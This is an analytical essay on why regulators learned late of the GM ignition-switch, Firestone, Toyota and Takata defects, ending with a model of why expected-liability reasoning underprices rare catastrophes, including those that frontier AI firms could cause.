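DeGiorgio broke with accepted GM practice by not changing the part number for the stronger switch, so nobody could tell a weak switch from a strong one without taking them apart. When investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with cars built after 2006, they could not explain why. In 2012 one of them asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and he said it had not changed in any relevant way. He has said he does not remember authorizing the new part. Some engineers did know about the change. A note from March 2007 mentions the stronger plunger, but it was in the file of a different inquiry.

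The new switch may not have met the specification. DeGette said that GM knew it did not when it approved the switch, but when GM engineers measured switches from scrapped cars in 2012, they found that those made from some point in 2006 were within specification. Either way, the new switch did not help people who had already bought cars with the old one.

### A matter of convenience

In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His central finding, in a passage quoted by GM Authority (2014), was that GM staff treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" problem because they did not understand that a driver whose key had slipped would also lose the airbags. Once they had classified the stalls this way, the repair was affected by cost considerations that "would have been immaterial had the problem been properly categorized",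 Valukas wrote, as quoted by MPR News.

Misclassification can cause a company to spend too little on safety even if it would willingly pay for any repair it recognized as a safety measure. Fixing a convenience problem has to justify its cost through happier customers and fewer warranty claims, and a 90-cent fix that prevents some annoyance may reasonably fail that test. The engineers made a business comparison in 2005, but it left out deaths because the switch had already been classified as a convenience problem.

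A 2010 recall supports Valukas's view that the label mattered. That March, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The ignition switch had been causing cars to lose power steering, along with other functions, for years. Nine days after the recall, a 29-year-old woman died in Georgia in a 2005 Cobalt whose ignition was in the "Accessory" position. Her family alleged that she had crashed because the power steering failed.

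It is less clear that cost would have been "immaterial" if GM had labeled the switch a safety problem. By 2012 GM's investigators knew the switch was disabling airbags, yet some staff still wanted to be sure the fix would be affordable before recalling any cars.

Valukas also blamed GM's committees. In early 2005 alone, engineers prepared proposals for two committees, CPIT and VAPIR. A presentation to VAPIR that March listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. For cars already on the road, a suspected defect had to go through an investigations group, a weekly review meeting, a logistics team and a review committee before three vice presidents could vote on a recall. Valukas wrote that "group after group and committee after committee" failed to act or acted too slowly, as quoted in The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

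Employees had names for what happened in these meetings. Mary Barra, who became GM's chief executive in January 2014, described the "GM nod", in which everyone agrees to a plan and then leaves the room without intending to carry it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others. Members of Congress read both descriptions aloud at a second hearing in June 2014, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

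### Did anyone trade safety for cost?

Valukas wrote that his team had found no evidence of any employee making an "explicit trade-off between safety and cost" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014). GM used this finding in its defence, arguing that it had regarded the switch as a customer-satisfaction issue, so its delay had never depended on a choice between cost and safety, according to Gardner Web's *GM Recall Probe Finds "Pattern of Incompetence and Neglect"*.

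Christy Goldsmith Romero, the special inspector general for the federal bailout programme that had rescued GM, disagreed. Her office helped investigate the company. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, she said that GM could have greatly reduced the risk for less than a dollar per vehicle, "but GM chose not to because of the cost".

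These statements can be reconciled. GM admitted that its engineers had rejected the fixes "citing cost and other factors", which supports Romero, and that they had first decided the switch was not a safety concern, which supports Valukas. But Valukas's finding depends heavily on the word "explicit", because the Cobalt's performance manager raised safety and asked that cost be set aside. At least some of the people involved had therefore heard the choice described in terms of safety and cost.

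GM's mistake about safety was probably an innocent one where the airbags were concerned. Valukas (2014), in his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, attributed the focus on cost to a failure to understand the defect and its consequences. GM's admissions, which prosecutors negotiated after their own investigation, also describe the people who reviewed the problem in 2005 as apparently unaware that the switch could disable the airbags.

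But a car that stalls in traffic without power steering is dangerous even if its airbags work. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 recalls and of a court case that GM lost. In October 2005, a GM employee's Impala, a different GM model, stalled at 45 miles per hour after hitting a pothole. She emailed colleagues that it was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled the Impala in June 2014, two days before the hearing at which a congressman read out her email.

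GM also had an interest in the milder label. During 2005, its staff met NHTSA officials to persuade them that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect, and the officials agreed. Accepting that the Cobalt's stalls were dangerous would have been awkward for that campaign and could have required a recall. The people choosing the label worked for a company that would save money if they wrongly chose the milder one, though this does not prove that anyone chose it dishonestly.

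It is fair to question how far to trust Valukas, because GM commissioned his report and he was chairman of Jenner & Block, GM's outside law firm, as Insurance Journal (2014) noted. He later signed the deferred prosecution agreement as one of GM's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". Tim Murphy, who chaired the House hearings, suggested subtitling it "Don't Assume Malfeasance When Incompetence Will Do."

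Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents in about 70 days. Prosecutors later praised the investigation, but a writer in ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers, judged the result "substantial, but not necessarily authoritative". The report is most convincing where it embarrasses GM and weakest on concealment. In June 2014 Valukas told the House committee that he had found nobody who deliberately withheld information they considered relevant to safety, but fifteen months later GM admitted to conduct that is hard to reconcile with his testimony.

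### Twenty months of concealment

People outside GM were the first to work out why the airbags had failed. After two teenage girls died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, state trooper Keith Young found the ignition in "Accessory" and concluded that this had disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion in 2007. GM had Young's report in its files that year, but none of the engineers investigating the switches recalled seeing it until 2014.

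NHTSA missed the connection too. In 2007 the head of its defects assessment division proposed investigating the Cobalt's airbags, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The agency decided not to, and passed up another chance in 2010.

GM's lawyers became worried before its engineers did. By early 2011, the lawyers handling claims from the crashes had noticed an ignition "anomaly" in several of them, which raised the prospect of punitive damages. They pressed the investigations group to act. In March 2012 engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. The group sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for scales for weighing fish, to measure the force needed to turn the key. In May they repeated the test with proper equipment and confirmed that most of the older switches were below specification.

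GM was then supposed to report the defect within five working days, but it took about 20 months. Staff kept the matter outside the normal recall process while they looked for the best remedy and tried to explain why newer cars were unaffected. A succession of executives, called "Executive Champions", oversaw the meetings. In October 2012 GM staff gave NHTSA a presentation on how methodically the company handled recalls. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch, after GM had certified that the cars' ignition systems were safe. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not inflate.

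In April 2013, the Georgia family's lawyer exposed the change of part by showing DeGiorgio X-rays of an old switch and a newer one with a visibly longer plunger. DeGiorgio denied knowing of the change, but he took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. That July, GM's outside lawyers warned that the family could argue compellingly that GM had "essentially" done nothing for nine years. GM paid $5 million to settle the legal risk from one death, more than the cost of putting stronger switches in every car it would later recall. It still did not begin the formal recall process until November.

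That month GM told NHTSA that its recall decisions took 13 days on average once an issue entered the formal process. This decision took 87 days. GM announced the first recall on February 7, 2014, covering about 700,000 vehicles, and expanded it within weeks to more than two million.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum. Representative Jan Schakowsky called this a slap on the wrist for a company with annual revenue of more than $150 billion. The fine equaled about two hours of that revenue. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal facts from a regulator and with wire fraud. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Prosecutors charged no individuals (Bloomberg, 2015). GM settled civil cases at about the same time (Automotive Fleet, *GM Settles Criminal, Civil Ignition-Switch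 Cases*, 2015), and its compensation fund for victims had by then paid out hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Thirteen deaths or 124?

GM's count of deaths linked to the switch was 13 in June 2014 and 15 by September 2015. That September, Bloomberg linked the switch to at least 124 deaths. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) uses the figure "at least 100".

The counts differ mostly because they use different criteria. GM included only crashes in which the switch may have helped stop the front airbags from inflating. That excludes a driver who lost power steering, went off the road and died in a crash where the airbags were not at issue, as the Georgia family alleged. The compensation fund accepted 124 death claims under criteria set by its administrator, Kenneth Feinberg. Proving what caused an old crash is often impossible, especially for the Ion, whose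 airbag module could not record anything after losing power. The true number is probably above 15, but 124 may be too high because a claim that qualifies for compensation is weaker evidence than a reconstructed crash.

### Would the fix have paid for itself?

GM recalled about 2.6 million cars. Using the higher estimate for the switch, fitting a stronger one to all of them at the factory would have cost

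2.6 million × $0.90 + $400,000 = $2.74 million

GM later forfeited $900 million. Suppose a manager in 2005 had wanted to know how likely that outcome had to be for the repair to pay for itself. The break-even probability p satisfies

p × $900 million = $2.74 million

so p is about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. If GM had been facing 330 such decisions and only one would end this badly, fixing all of them would have cost no more than the forfeiture. Counting the fine and the payments to victims would lower the threshold further. (The cost of the recall would too, but the $1.7 billion reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *Pattern of 'incompetence and neglect' but no conspiracy* includes GM's other recalls in early 2014.)

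This calculation overstates the case for the repair in some ways. A company that discounts at 10 percent a year would value $900 million due in 2015 at about $347 million in 2005, which raises the threshold to 0.8 percent. GM had also sold many of the cars before the first inquiry closed, and repairing those would have cost far more than 90 cents each. More seriously, the $900 million punished GM for what it hid after 2012, which a manager in 2005 would have had no reason to expect. That manager could have counted only the payments to victims. If those came to $200 million, the lowest amount that "hundreds of millions" allows, the threshold is about 1.4 percent, which is still low for a fault that customers, journalists and GM's own executives had all experienced.

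So even a company that cared only about its own expected liability should probably have fitted the stronger switch. The price GM put on a life would hardly have mattered, because even at $200,000 per death, the figure Ford and Ivey used in 1973, GM's own count of 15 deaths comes to $3 million, which is more than the switches would have cost. At the Department of Transportation's 1993 value of $2.5 million per death, it comes to $37.5 million.

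The engineers' mistake was to leave deaths out of their calculation altogether, so a higher value of life would not have changed the result. When they closed the first inquiry in March 2005, GM already knew of the two fatal Ion crashes from the year before. At $2.5 million each, those two deaths alone would have outweighed the $2.74 million, although nobody could have told from the Ions' data that the switch was to blame.

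## Why did regulators learn so late of the Firestone, Toyota and Takata defects?

The makers knew of all three defects well before NHTSA acted, and American law mostly let them decide what to tell the agency. NHTSA staff also failed to follow up on some warnings. GM's 20-month delay over its ignition switch had precedents, starting with the Firestone tyre scandal in 2000.

### Firestone's claims and Ford's foreign repairs

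In the 1990s the tread on some Firestone tyres began to peel off at speed. Many of the tyres were on Ford Explorers, tall vehicles that could roll over when a tyre failed. *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a staff report for Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gives a toll of at least 174 deaths and over 700 injuries.

Firestone had the best evidence in the claims customers had filed over damage and injuries. Its staff tracked what the claims would cost but did not use them to measure how safe the tyres were. No law required the company to send the claims to NHTSA.

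Ford had evidence from abroad. In 1999 it began replacing Firestone tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries, and it later did the same in Venezuela and South-East Asia. It did not tell NHTSA, and had no legal duty to. A Ford memo from March 1999 recorded that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about the Gulf programme, partly because they thought the American authorities would have to be notified.

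NHTSA also missed a chance to catch the Firestone defect earlier. In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm sent the agency a list of 21 tread failures, but nobody there pursued it. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on crashes involving the tyres. Firestone recalled the tyres that August, when about 6.5 million of them were still in use.

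Congress responded within months with the TREAD Act, which created "early warning reports". *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, describes what manufacturers must now submit.

| Information | What NHTSA receives |
|---|---|
| Customer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims, dealers' field reports | Quarterly counts, for listed components and conditions only |
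| Other field reports on failures | The documents themselves, for listed components and conditions only |
| Claims and notices of death or injury | Details of every one, whatever the component |
| Service bulletins to dealers, advisories to consumers | Notice of each |
| Recalls abroad of vehicles similar to American ones | Notice of each |

Under these rules, Firestone would have had to hand over its injury claims, and Ford would probably have had to report the replacements in the Gulf. But the Act still left the maker to decide whether a defect exists.

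### Toyota's $100 million "win"

In 2007 NHTSA began investigating the Lexus ES350, a Toyota sedan, after drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. One cause was the thick rubber floor mat, which could slide forward and trap the accelerator pedal if it was loose or made for another model. That year Toyota's engineers found that several models were prone to this, partly because a fully pressed pedal left no gap above the floor. Toyota did not share these results with NHTSA, and in September it negotiated a recall that covered 55,000 mats but no cars.

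An internal Toyota email at the time called this a victory, because recalling the pedals could have meant "upwards of $100 million + in unnecessary costs". The email appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota admitted was accurate when it settled a criminal case in 2014.

The same sum appears in a presentation to Yoshi Inaba, Toyota's top executive in North America, which CNNMoney's *Toyota* (2010) dates to July 6, 2009. The slides, which Toyota later gave to Congress, list "Wins" by its safety staff in Washington. One is the "equipment" recall on the Camry and ES, which "saved $100M+, w/ no defect found". The staff also claimed to have saved about $124 million from extra time to meet a side-impact rule, and $11 million on one model from a delay to a door-lock rule. In their notes, they complained that regulators were forcing recalls over issues that had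 not historically counted as safety issues.

Toyota replied that customers' safety was its first priority, and that "to conclude otherwise on the basis of one internal presentation is wrong" (UPI, 2010). One slide would be thin evidence, since lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their achievements to their boss, but the 2007 email, written at the time of the recall, gives the same figure.

The $100 million figure covers only Toyota's private cost, not the harm a recall might have prevented. At $9.1 million per death, the Transportation Department's figure for 2012, a pedal recall at that price would have had to prevent 11 deaths to be worthwhile. Toyota could have argued that it would prevent fewer, but neither the slides nor the admitted facts contain an estimate of how many deaths a recall would prevent.

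After the mat recall, Toyota's engineers adopted a guideline requiring at least 10 millimetres between a fully pressed pedal and the floor. The company applied it only to models getting a full redesign, which happened every three to five years. Meanwhile, NHTSA learned of a serious crash in a car whose owner had kept the recalled mat. It pressed Toyota to write to owners again, and Toyota did so in January 2009, according to the Transportation Secretary's testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2012).

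That August, a dealer near San Diego lent a family a Lexus ES350 with a floor mat made for a larger model. The mat trapped the accelerator, the car reached more than 100 miles per hour, and all four people in it died.

### The pedal that stuck

Toyota also knew of a second cause, a plastic part inside some accelerator pedals that could make them stick when partly pressed. European drivers had reported this in 2008 and early 2009, and Toyota's engineers had made at least a preliminary finding that it was a defect with safety implications. In the spring of 2009 Toyota quietly had the supplier change the pedals in new European cars. It held no recall there, so NHTSA did not learn of the problem through the TREAD Act's rule on foreign recalls. Makers also generally don't have to tell the agency about a design change unless it addresses a safety defect.

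The U.S. Department of Justice gives an unusually exact chronology of what followed in the United States:

- **August 2009.** Technicians reported sticking pedals in a Camry and a Matrix. Staff in California told headquarters that the Matrix case was "critical".
- **September.** An employee listed 39 warranty claims that might have the same cause and gave the problem the highest priority. Toyota then reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car.
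- **October 5.** Engineers ordered an "urgent" change for American cars, with a new part number and the scrapping of old stock.
- **October 21.** Engineers and the group in charge of recalls cancelled the order. They had staff pass on the cancellation orally and told them to put nothing in writing.
- **November 17.** Toyota told NHTSA about three Corollas and several other reports, but left out the European history, the earlier American cases and the cancelled repair.
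- **December 10.** Toyota ordered the change again, now as a "minor" one that kept the part number and let factories use up the defective pedals.
- **January 2010.** Toyota disclosed the problem on the 16th and filed for a recall on the 21st.

Toyota admitted that it cancelled the October order to keep NHTSA from learning of the problem, and that it called the December change minor for the same reason. Because Toyota cancelled the order, its factories kept fitting pedals that its engineers had wanted to scrap for at least seven weeks. Toyota also forbade a bulletin telling American dealers how to fix the pedals, because it would have had to give NHTSA a copy. The duty to report bulletins may have protected drivers in other cases, but here it gave Toyota a reason to withhold repair instructions from dealers.

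Toyota's handling of the floor mats followed similar reasoning. After the San Diego crash, it recalled eight models that NHTSA had chosen, mostly from the agency's own complaint data. The recall left out the Corolla, although Toyota's tests indicated that it was one of the three worst models for trapped pedals. In a November directive, Toyota told engineers not to improve any other model before its next full redesign, because people might think the company had "admitted having defective vehicles". In public, Toyota said it had addressed the root cause.

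When Toyota finally presented its history of the sticking pedals to NHTSA, one employee who then read the European reports reportedly exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told." Toyota told Congress that it had first learned of American cases in October 2009, but it had been investigating them since August. The date it gave was only two months too late, but it made Toyota appear to have fixed the problem within about 90 days of discovering it.

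Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud but deferred the case for three years under an agreement in which Toyota paid $1.2 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). An independent monitor could examine whether Toyota's safety statements were true and whether news of accidents reached its engineers, but not whether its recall decisions were correct. The payment equalled about two and a half days of Toyota's automotive revenue in the year to March 2010. NHTSA's penalties came to just over $66 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*), or roughly three hours of that revenue.

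Many people suspected a third cause, in the electronics, and at Congress's request NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA in March 2010. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that they found no evidence of an electronic defect. The engineers were more cautious than some of the headlines, writing that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system" and that two faults could in theory combine to cause unintended acceleration, according to The Legal Examiner, a law blog. The study makes hidden software faults an unlikely explanation for most of the complaints. It does not excuse Toyota's failure to disclose defects, because the ones the company concealed were mechanical.

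### Takata's cheaper propellant

Takata, a Japanese supplier, was one of the world's three largest makers of airbags. In a crash, propellant burns inside a steel canister called the inflator and fills the airbag with gas. Around 2001 Takata began using ammonium nitrate as the propellant's main ingredient, which made inflators smaller and cheaper and their fumes less toxic. But moisture and repeated temperature changes can make ammonium nitrate tablets less dense. The tablets then burn too fast, and the canister can burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car.

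The main public account of what Takata knew comes from Nelson's staff, who had reviewed more than 13,000 company documents by June 2015. The company's emails and memos are better evidence than the newspaper interviews from which the staff took many of their more colourful details. Two former employees, for example, told the *New York Times* that after an airbag ruptured in Alabama in 2004, Takata secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards, found two that cracked and had the data deleted. Takata said it did no such tests that year.

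In January 2005 Bob Schubert, an airbag engineer at Takata, wrote to a vice president that the company was misreporting validation tests for its PSDI-5 inflator. These tests show customers whether a part meets their requirements. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's follow-up report (2016), which prints his main findings, Schubert listed eight changes to the original test reports. Staff had recorded failed tests as passes, removed some results, and altered data that was "clearly in violation of the customer spec". They had also changed some results that were already acceptable.

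In 2006 a Takata manager wrote that colleagues had "cherry picked" validation reports and intimidated someone into creating fictitious ones. In 2010, after two drivers had died, an internal presentation recorded that the company's Japanese office had received poor results for an experimental inflator, "but altered them and reported good results to Honda".

Takata responded to each document. It said that Schubert's examples had no direct connection with the ruptures or with the PSDI-5 inflators it later recalled, that the people who wrote the 2006 emails had no first-hand knowledge, and that the experimental inflator never went into production. These replies matter because the part that fails may not be the one whose test was falsified. They became harder to accept in 2017, when Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and admitted that it had used false test data for about 15 years to get carmakers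 to buy its inflators.

Takata also halted its global safety audits from 2009 to 2011 for financial reasons, according to emails obtained by the Senate Commerce Committee. Takata replied that these audits dealt with employees' safe handling of explosives and had nothing to do with product quality, IndustryWeek reported. The programme's name, Global Pyrotechnic Safety, supports that. But when an auditor returned to the plant in Monclova, Mexico, in May 2011, he found badly closed bags of ammonium nitrate and contaminated propellant stored near good material. Such bags let in moisture, and a mix-up could put bad propellant into an airbag, so the audits could have caught hazards to drivers as well as to workers. The auditor noted that his report would not go to headquarters in Tokyo.

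Employees described a strong incentive to keep shipping. Carmakers held few parts in stock, so a late delivery could stop an assembly line, and workers at a Takata distribution centre heard that each minute of stoppage could cost the company tens of thousands of dollars. That cost would be immediate and certain, while the cost of a defective inflator might come ten years later or fall on somebody else.

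### A recall that kept growing

In 2007 Honda told Takata that airbags had ruptured in three Civics. Takata gave Honda a theory about moisture that September, but Honda did not start a recall for another 14 months. The recall covered fewer than 4,000 American cars at first, and carmakers widened it repeatedly over the next eight years.

| Date | Recalled in the United States | Explanation at the time |
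|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 3,940 Hondas | Damp propellant from a few weeks of production in 2000 |
| Mid-2009 | About 440,000 Hondas | Low-density tablets from one press, up to February 2001 |
| February 2010 | 379,000 Hondas | All tablets from that press |
| April 2011 | 833,277 Hondas | About 2,400 suspect replacement inflators that Honda could not trace |
| Spring 2013 | About 1.9 million cars of five makes | Two factory errors, in Washington State and Mexico |
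| May 2015 | About 34 million inflators | Years of heat and humidity, among other causes |
| May 2016 | Potentially more than 60 million inflators in all | Every front inflator using ammonium nitrate without a drying agent |

Regulators learned of the Takata defect late partly because it was hard to diagnose. It took years to develop, and in 2015 neither Takata nor outside researchers could fully explain why some inflators burst and similar ones did not. But each explanation limited the problem to a particular batch, so each recall could stay small.

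In March 2013 a director in Takata's inflator group had to explain to a carmaker which cars a recall should cover. In notes quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called the basis for the recall's 2002 cut-off "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records" and warned that using it would mean either recalling sound parts or missing suspect ones. He took this to a senior vice president and refused to attend any meeting about the cut-off. The vice president arranged for someone else to give the presentation. These are one man's private notes, so they can't establish whether anyone meant to deceive the carmaker. Still, 15 months later Takata told carmakers that some of its production records were incomplete, and five carmakers expanded their recalls.

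Takata pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1 billion: $850 million to carmakers, $125 million (one eighth of the total) to injured people and bereaved families, and a $25 million fine. In June 2017 the company filed for bankruptcy, and a rival bought most of its business.

Claims Journal's *Gov't Report Accuses NHTSA of Inadequate Recall Monitoring* (2018) reported at least 23 deaths and about 300 injuries worldwide from Takata's airbags. At the Transportation Department's current value of $14.2 million per death, 23 deaths come to $327 million, well over twice the victims' fund, without counting injuries. Some victims could also claim from the carmakers, which were still solvent. By 2025 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States alone. Damages could no longer do much to punish or deter Takata, and this limit matters even more when a single accident can cause more harm than a company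 is worth.

### What NHTSA did with its warnings

Honda reported the Alabama rupture to NHTSA in 2004. The report was one of 245 about injuries or deaths that Honda submitted that year, and it led to no action.

NHTSA looked at the airbags directly in November 2009, but asked only whether Honda's two recalls had covered enough cars and come soon enough. Takata told the agency that no other carmaker had bought the same or substantially similar inflators. NHTSA closed the inquiry on May 6, 2010, satisfied with the recalls' scope and timing. It did not reopen the inquiry in April 2013, when Takata reported a possible defect in inflators used by six carmakers. Six more ruptures in hot, humid Florida and Puerto Rico prompted it to open a new investigation in June 2014.

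The 2010 decision looks worse in hindsight, because NHTSA did not have Takata's altered data at the time. But the agency also did little to check the data it did receive, which is harder to excuse. The head of its defects office told the DOT Office of Inspector General that it relied on an "honor system". Congress had given NHTSA the power to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance with the early warning rules, but the agency had never used it. Staff requests for the documents behind the quarterly counts fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

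In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees asked a carmaker why its early warning data did not match the deaths and injuries it had reported in an airbag recall. The carmaker never fully explained, and NHTSA did not pursue it. In October 2014 the carmaker volunteered that it had left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its early warning reports. The inspector general does not name the carmaker, but the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies it as Honda. NHTSA fined Honda $70 million over early warning reports and warranty claims. Even if the whole fine had been for the 1,700 omitted claims, it would have been about $41,000 per claim.

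Honest reports were often of little use too. Makers had to sort a car's parts, which can number more than 15,000, into 24 categories. A faulty airbag component inside a seat could count as an airbag, seat or electrical problem. When makers asked which category to use, NHTSA let them decide. Staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". NHTSA's analysts also had no baseline for what the figures would look like without a defect, so they could not tell a real trend from chance.

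NHTSA's main source of information was complaints from drivers. It received about 330 a day, and screeners set aside around 90 percent of them. In June 2007, GM gave the agency a Wisconsin trooper's report that linked a Cobalt's ignition switch to its airbag failure. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, and neither noted the link.

NHTSA became tougher once the scale of the Takata problem was clear. In November 2014 it demanded a national recall of driver's airbags, and when Takata refused, the agency kept pressing until the company acknowledged the defect in May 2015. It also fined Takata $14,000 a day, or about $5 million a year, for incomplete answers. But in a Senate speech, *Takata Airbags*, Nelson (2016) attacked the agency for letting Takata keep making ammonium nitrate inflators.

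Many of those inflators went into recalled cars. By March 2016, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Takata Recalls* (2016), carmakers had fitted more than 2.1 million replacements of the same type, without a drying agent, and would have to replace them again. NHTSA could reasonably defend this, because the propellant takes years to deteriorate and a new inflator was safer than an old one. The slow pace of repairs is harder to defend. By that month, no carmaker had repaired even 40 percent of its recalled cars, and the inspector general later found that the agency's "minimal action" may have slowed the recalls between 2008 and 2015.

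### Five ways to fail to disclose

These cases and GM's involve five kinds of disclosure failure. The failures call for different remedies, and a reporting duty addresses only some of them well.

| Failure | Example | Would required reports expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Not looking:** nobody collects or studies the evidence | Takata halts its audits for two years | No, because there is nothing to report |
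| **Not connecting:** somebody has the evidence and misses what it means | NHTSA staff overlook the trooper's report | Only if the regulator has people able to analyse them |
| **Narrowing the recall:** a company admits a problem but limits which products it covers | Toyota recalls 55,000 mats and no cars | Only if they include test results for the products left out |
| **Altering data:** staff change results before others see them | Takata sends Honda false results in 2010 | No, because the reports would be false too; outsiders have to run their own tests |
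| **Delaying the report:** a company knows of a defect and waits | Toyota cancels its pedal repair to keep it from NHTSA | Often, but usually afterwards, from dated documents |

Not looking for defects is the hardest of these practices to punish. Prosecutors charged Toyota, GM and Takata with fraud, which requires that people knew something and misled others about it. A company that cancels its audits saves money and has less to conceal.

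## Why does expected-liability arithmetic fail for rare catastrophes?

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If it could cause a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets, its expected liability will leave out part of the harm, and it will spend too little on safety if it spends only what that liability justifies. Takata went bankrupt over a defect that killed a few dozen people, and the damages from a worse accident could exceed the assets of a far richer company. Insolvency is probably the largest of several reasons why a company's liability for a rare catastrophe falls short of the total harm.

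### A one-line model

Suppose a company cares only about money. It buys a precaution if

c < Δp × q × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) means the smaller of H and W.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Yearly cost of the precaution | $2 billion |
| Δp | Fall in the yearly probability of the harm | 0.1 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.1% |
| q | Chance that the company has to pay, if the harm happens | 100% at first, then 50% |
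| H | Harm to everyone | $5 trillion |
| W | What the company is worth | $1.75 trillion |

For society, the precaution is worth buying if its cost, c, is less than the expected harm it prevents, Δp × H. This is the Hand formula applied to a fall in risk. Here the precaution costs $2 billion and prevents 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion, in expected harm, so it is worth buying.

The company gets a different answer because it can lose at most $1.75 trillion. Even if it would certainly have to pay for the harm, the precaution saves it an expected $1.75 billion, which is too little to justify the cost, so it declines. If it would have to pay only half the time, the expected saving drops to $875 million, or 17.5 cents for every dollar of expected harm prevented.

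A harm of $5 trillion is enormous but has precedents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

The dollar value placed on a life decided the result of Ford's 1973 memo, but it makes no difference here. If the company doubled that value, H would rise and W would still be smaller.

### Harm that nobody can prove

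The symbol q accounts for all the reasons a company might not pay for a harm it causes. Victims may never learn what hurt them, or may know but be unable to prove it.

Some companies can influence q. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer deciding how to release an AI model. It can run the model on its own servers, where it can log what people do with it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and modify. Publishing the weights is riskier, and it also makes harm harder to trace, because if a criminal uses them in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model the criminal used.

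In the model, a company has a strong financial incentive to keep fewer records. If the catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year, and the chance that anyone could prove the company's part in it (q) is 50%, the company's expected liability for the year is 0.2% × 50% × $1.75 trillion, or $1.75 billion. Halving either probability would save it $875 million, and keeping fewer records, which makes proof harder, probably costs much less than $2 billion.

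Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law slightly discourages companies from choosing the riskier release, because a jury may decide that doing so without a good reason was itself careless. Strict liability lacks this deterrent because the company's reasons don't matter.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a judgment in full "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

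In Shavell's model, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the loss. Society wants to minimize

x + p(x)ℓ

but someone with assets y smaller than ℓ, who is neutral about risk and liable for every accident, minimizes

x + p(x)y

Each extra dollar of care still lowers the probability of harm, but that reduction now saves the person less in expected liability, so they stop spending sooner. Below some level of assets, they take no care at all.

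In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may run the plant with too little care, and it may also build the plant when it shouldn't.

A third consequence is that a company stops caring how large a disaster is once the disaster would ruin it. For example, a safeguard might leave the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.2% but shrink the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion. This would reduce society's expected losses by $6 billion a year, but the company would gain nothing because either disaster would bankrupt it.

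Such a company also won't willingly buy enough insurance. Full cover for the $5 trillion would cost $10 billion a year at a fair price, and $6.5 billion of that would pay for losses the company would otherwise leave to its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that any one company can insure at most about $20 billion, so it couldn't buy full cover anyway. Proposed remedies include requiring minimum assets or insurance, which *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses, and making rival companies cover the shortfall, as Friedman suggests.

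Friedman treats the cap on liability as a main reason why AI companies underinvest in safety. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expected to agree but concluded that other distortions matter more. They are mostly talking about different disasters. Trout asked whether the companies could pay $20 billion and found that the largest technology firms easily could. For those firms, the harm H is smaller than their wealth W, so the cap doesn't reduce what they would pay. Friedman has pandemics in mind, which no company could pay for, and is right about harms on the scale of $5 trillion.

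Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, that found strong signs of the problem in practice. Companies can make it worse by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

### Does negligence do better than strict liability?

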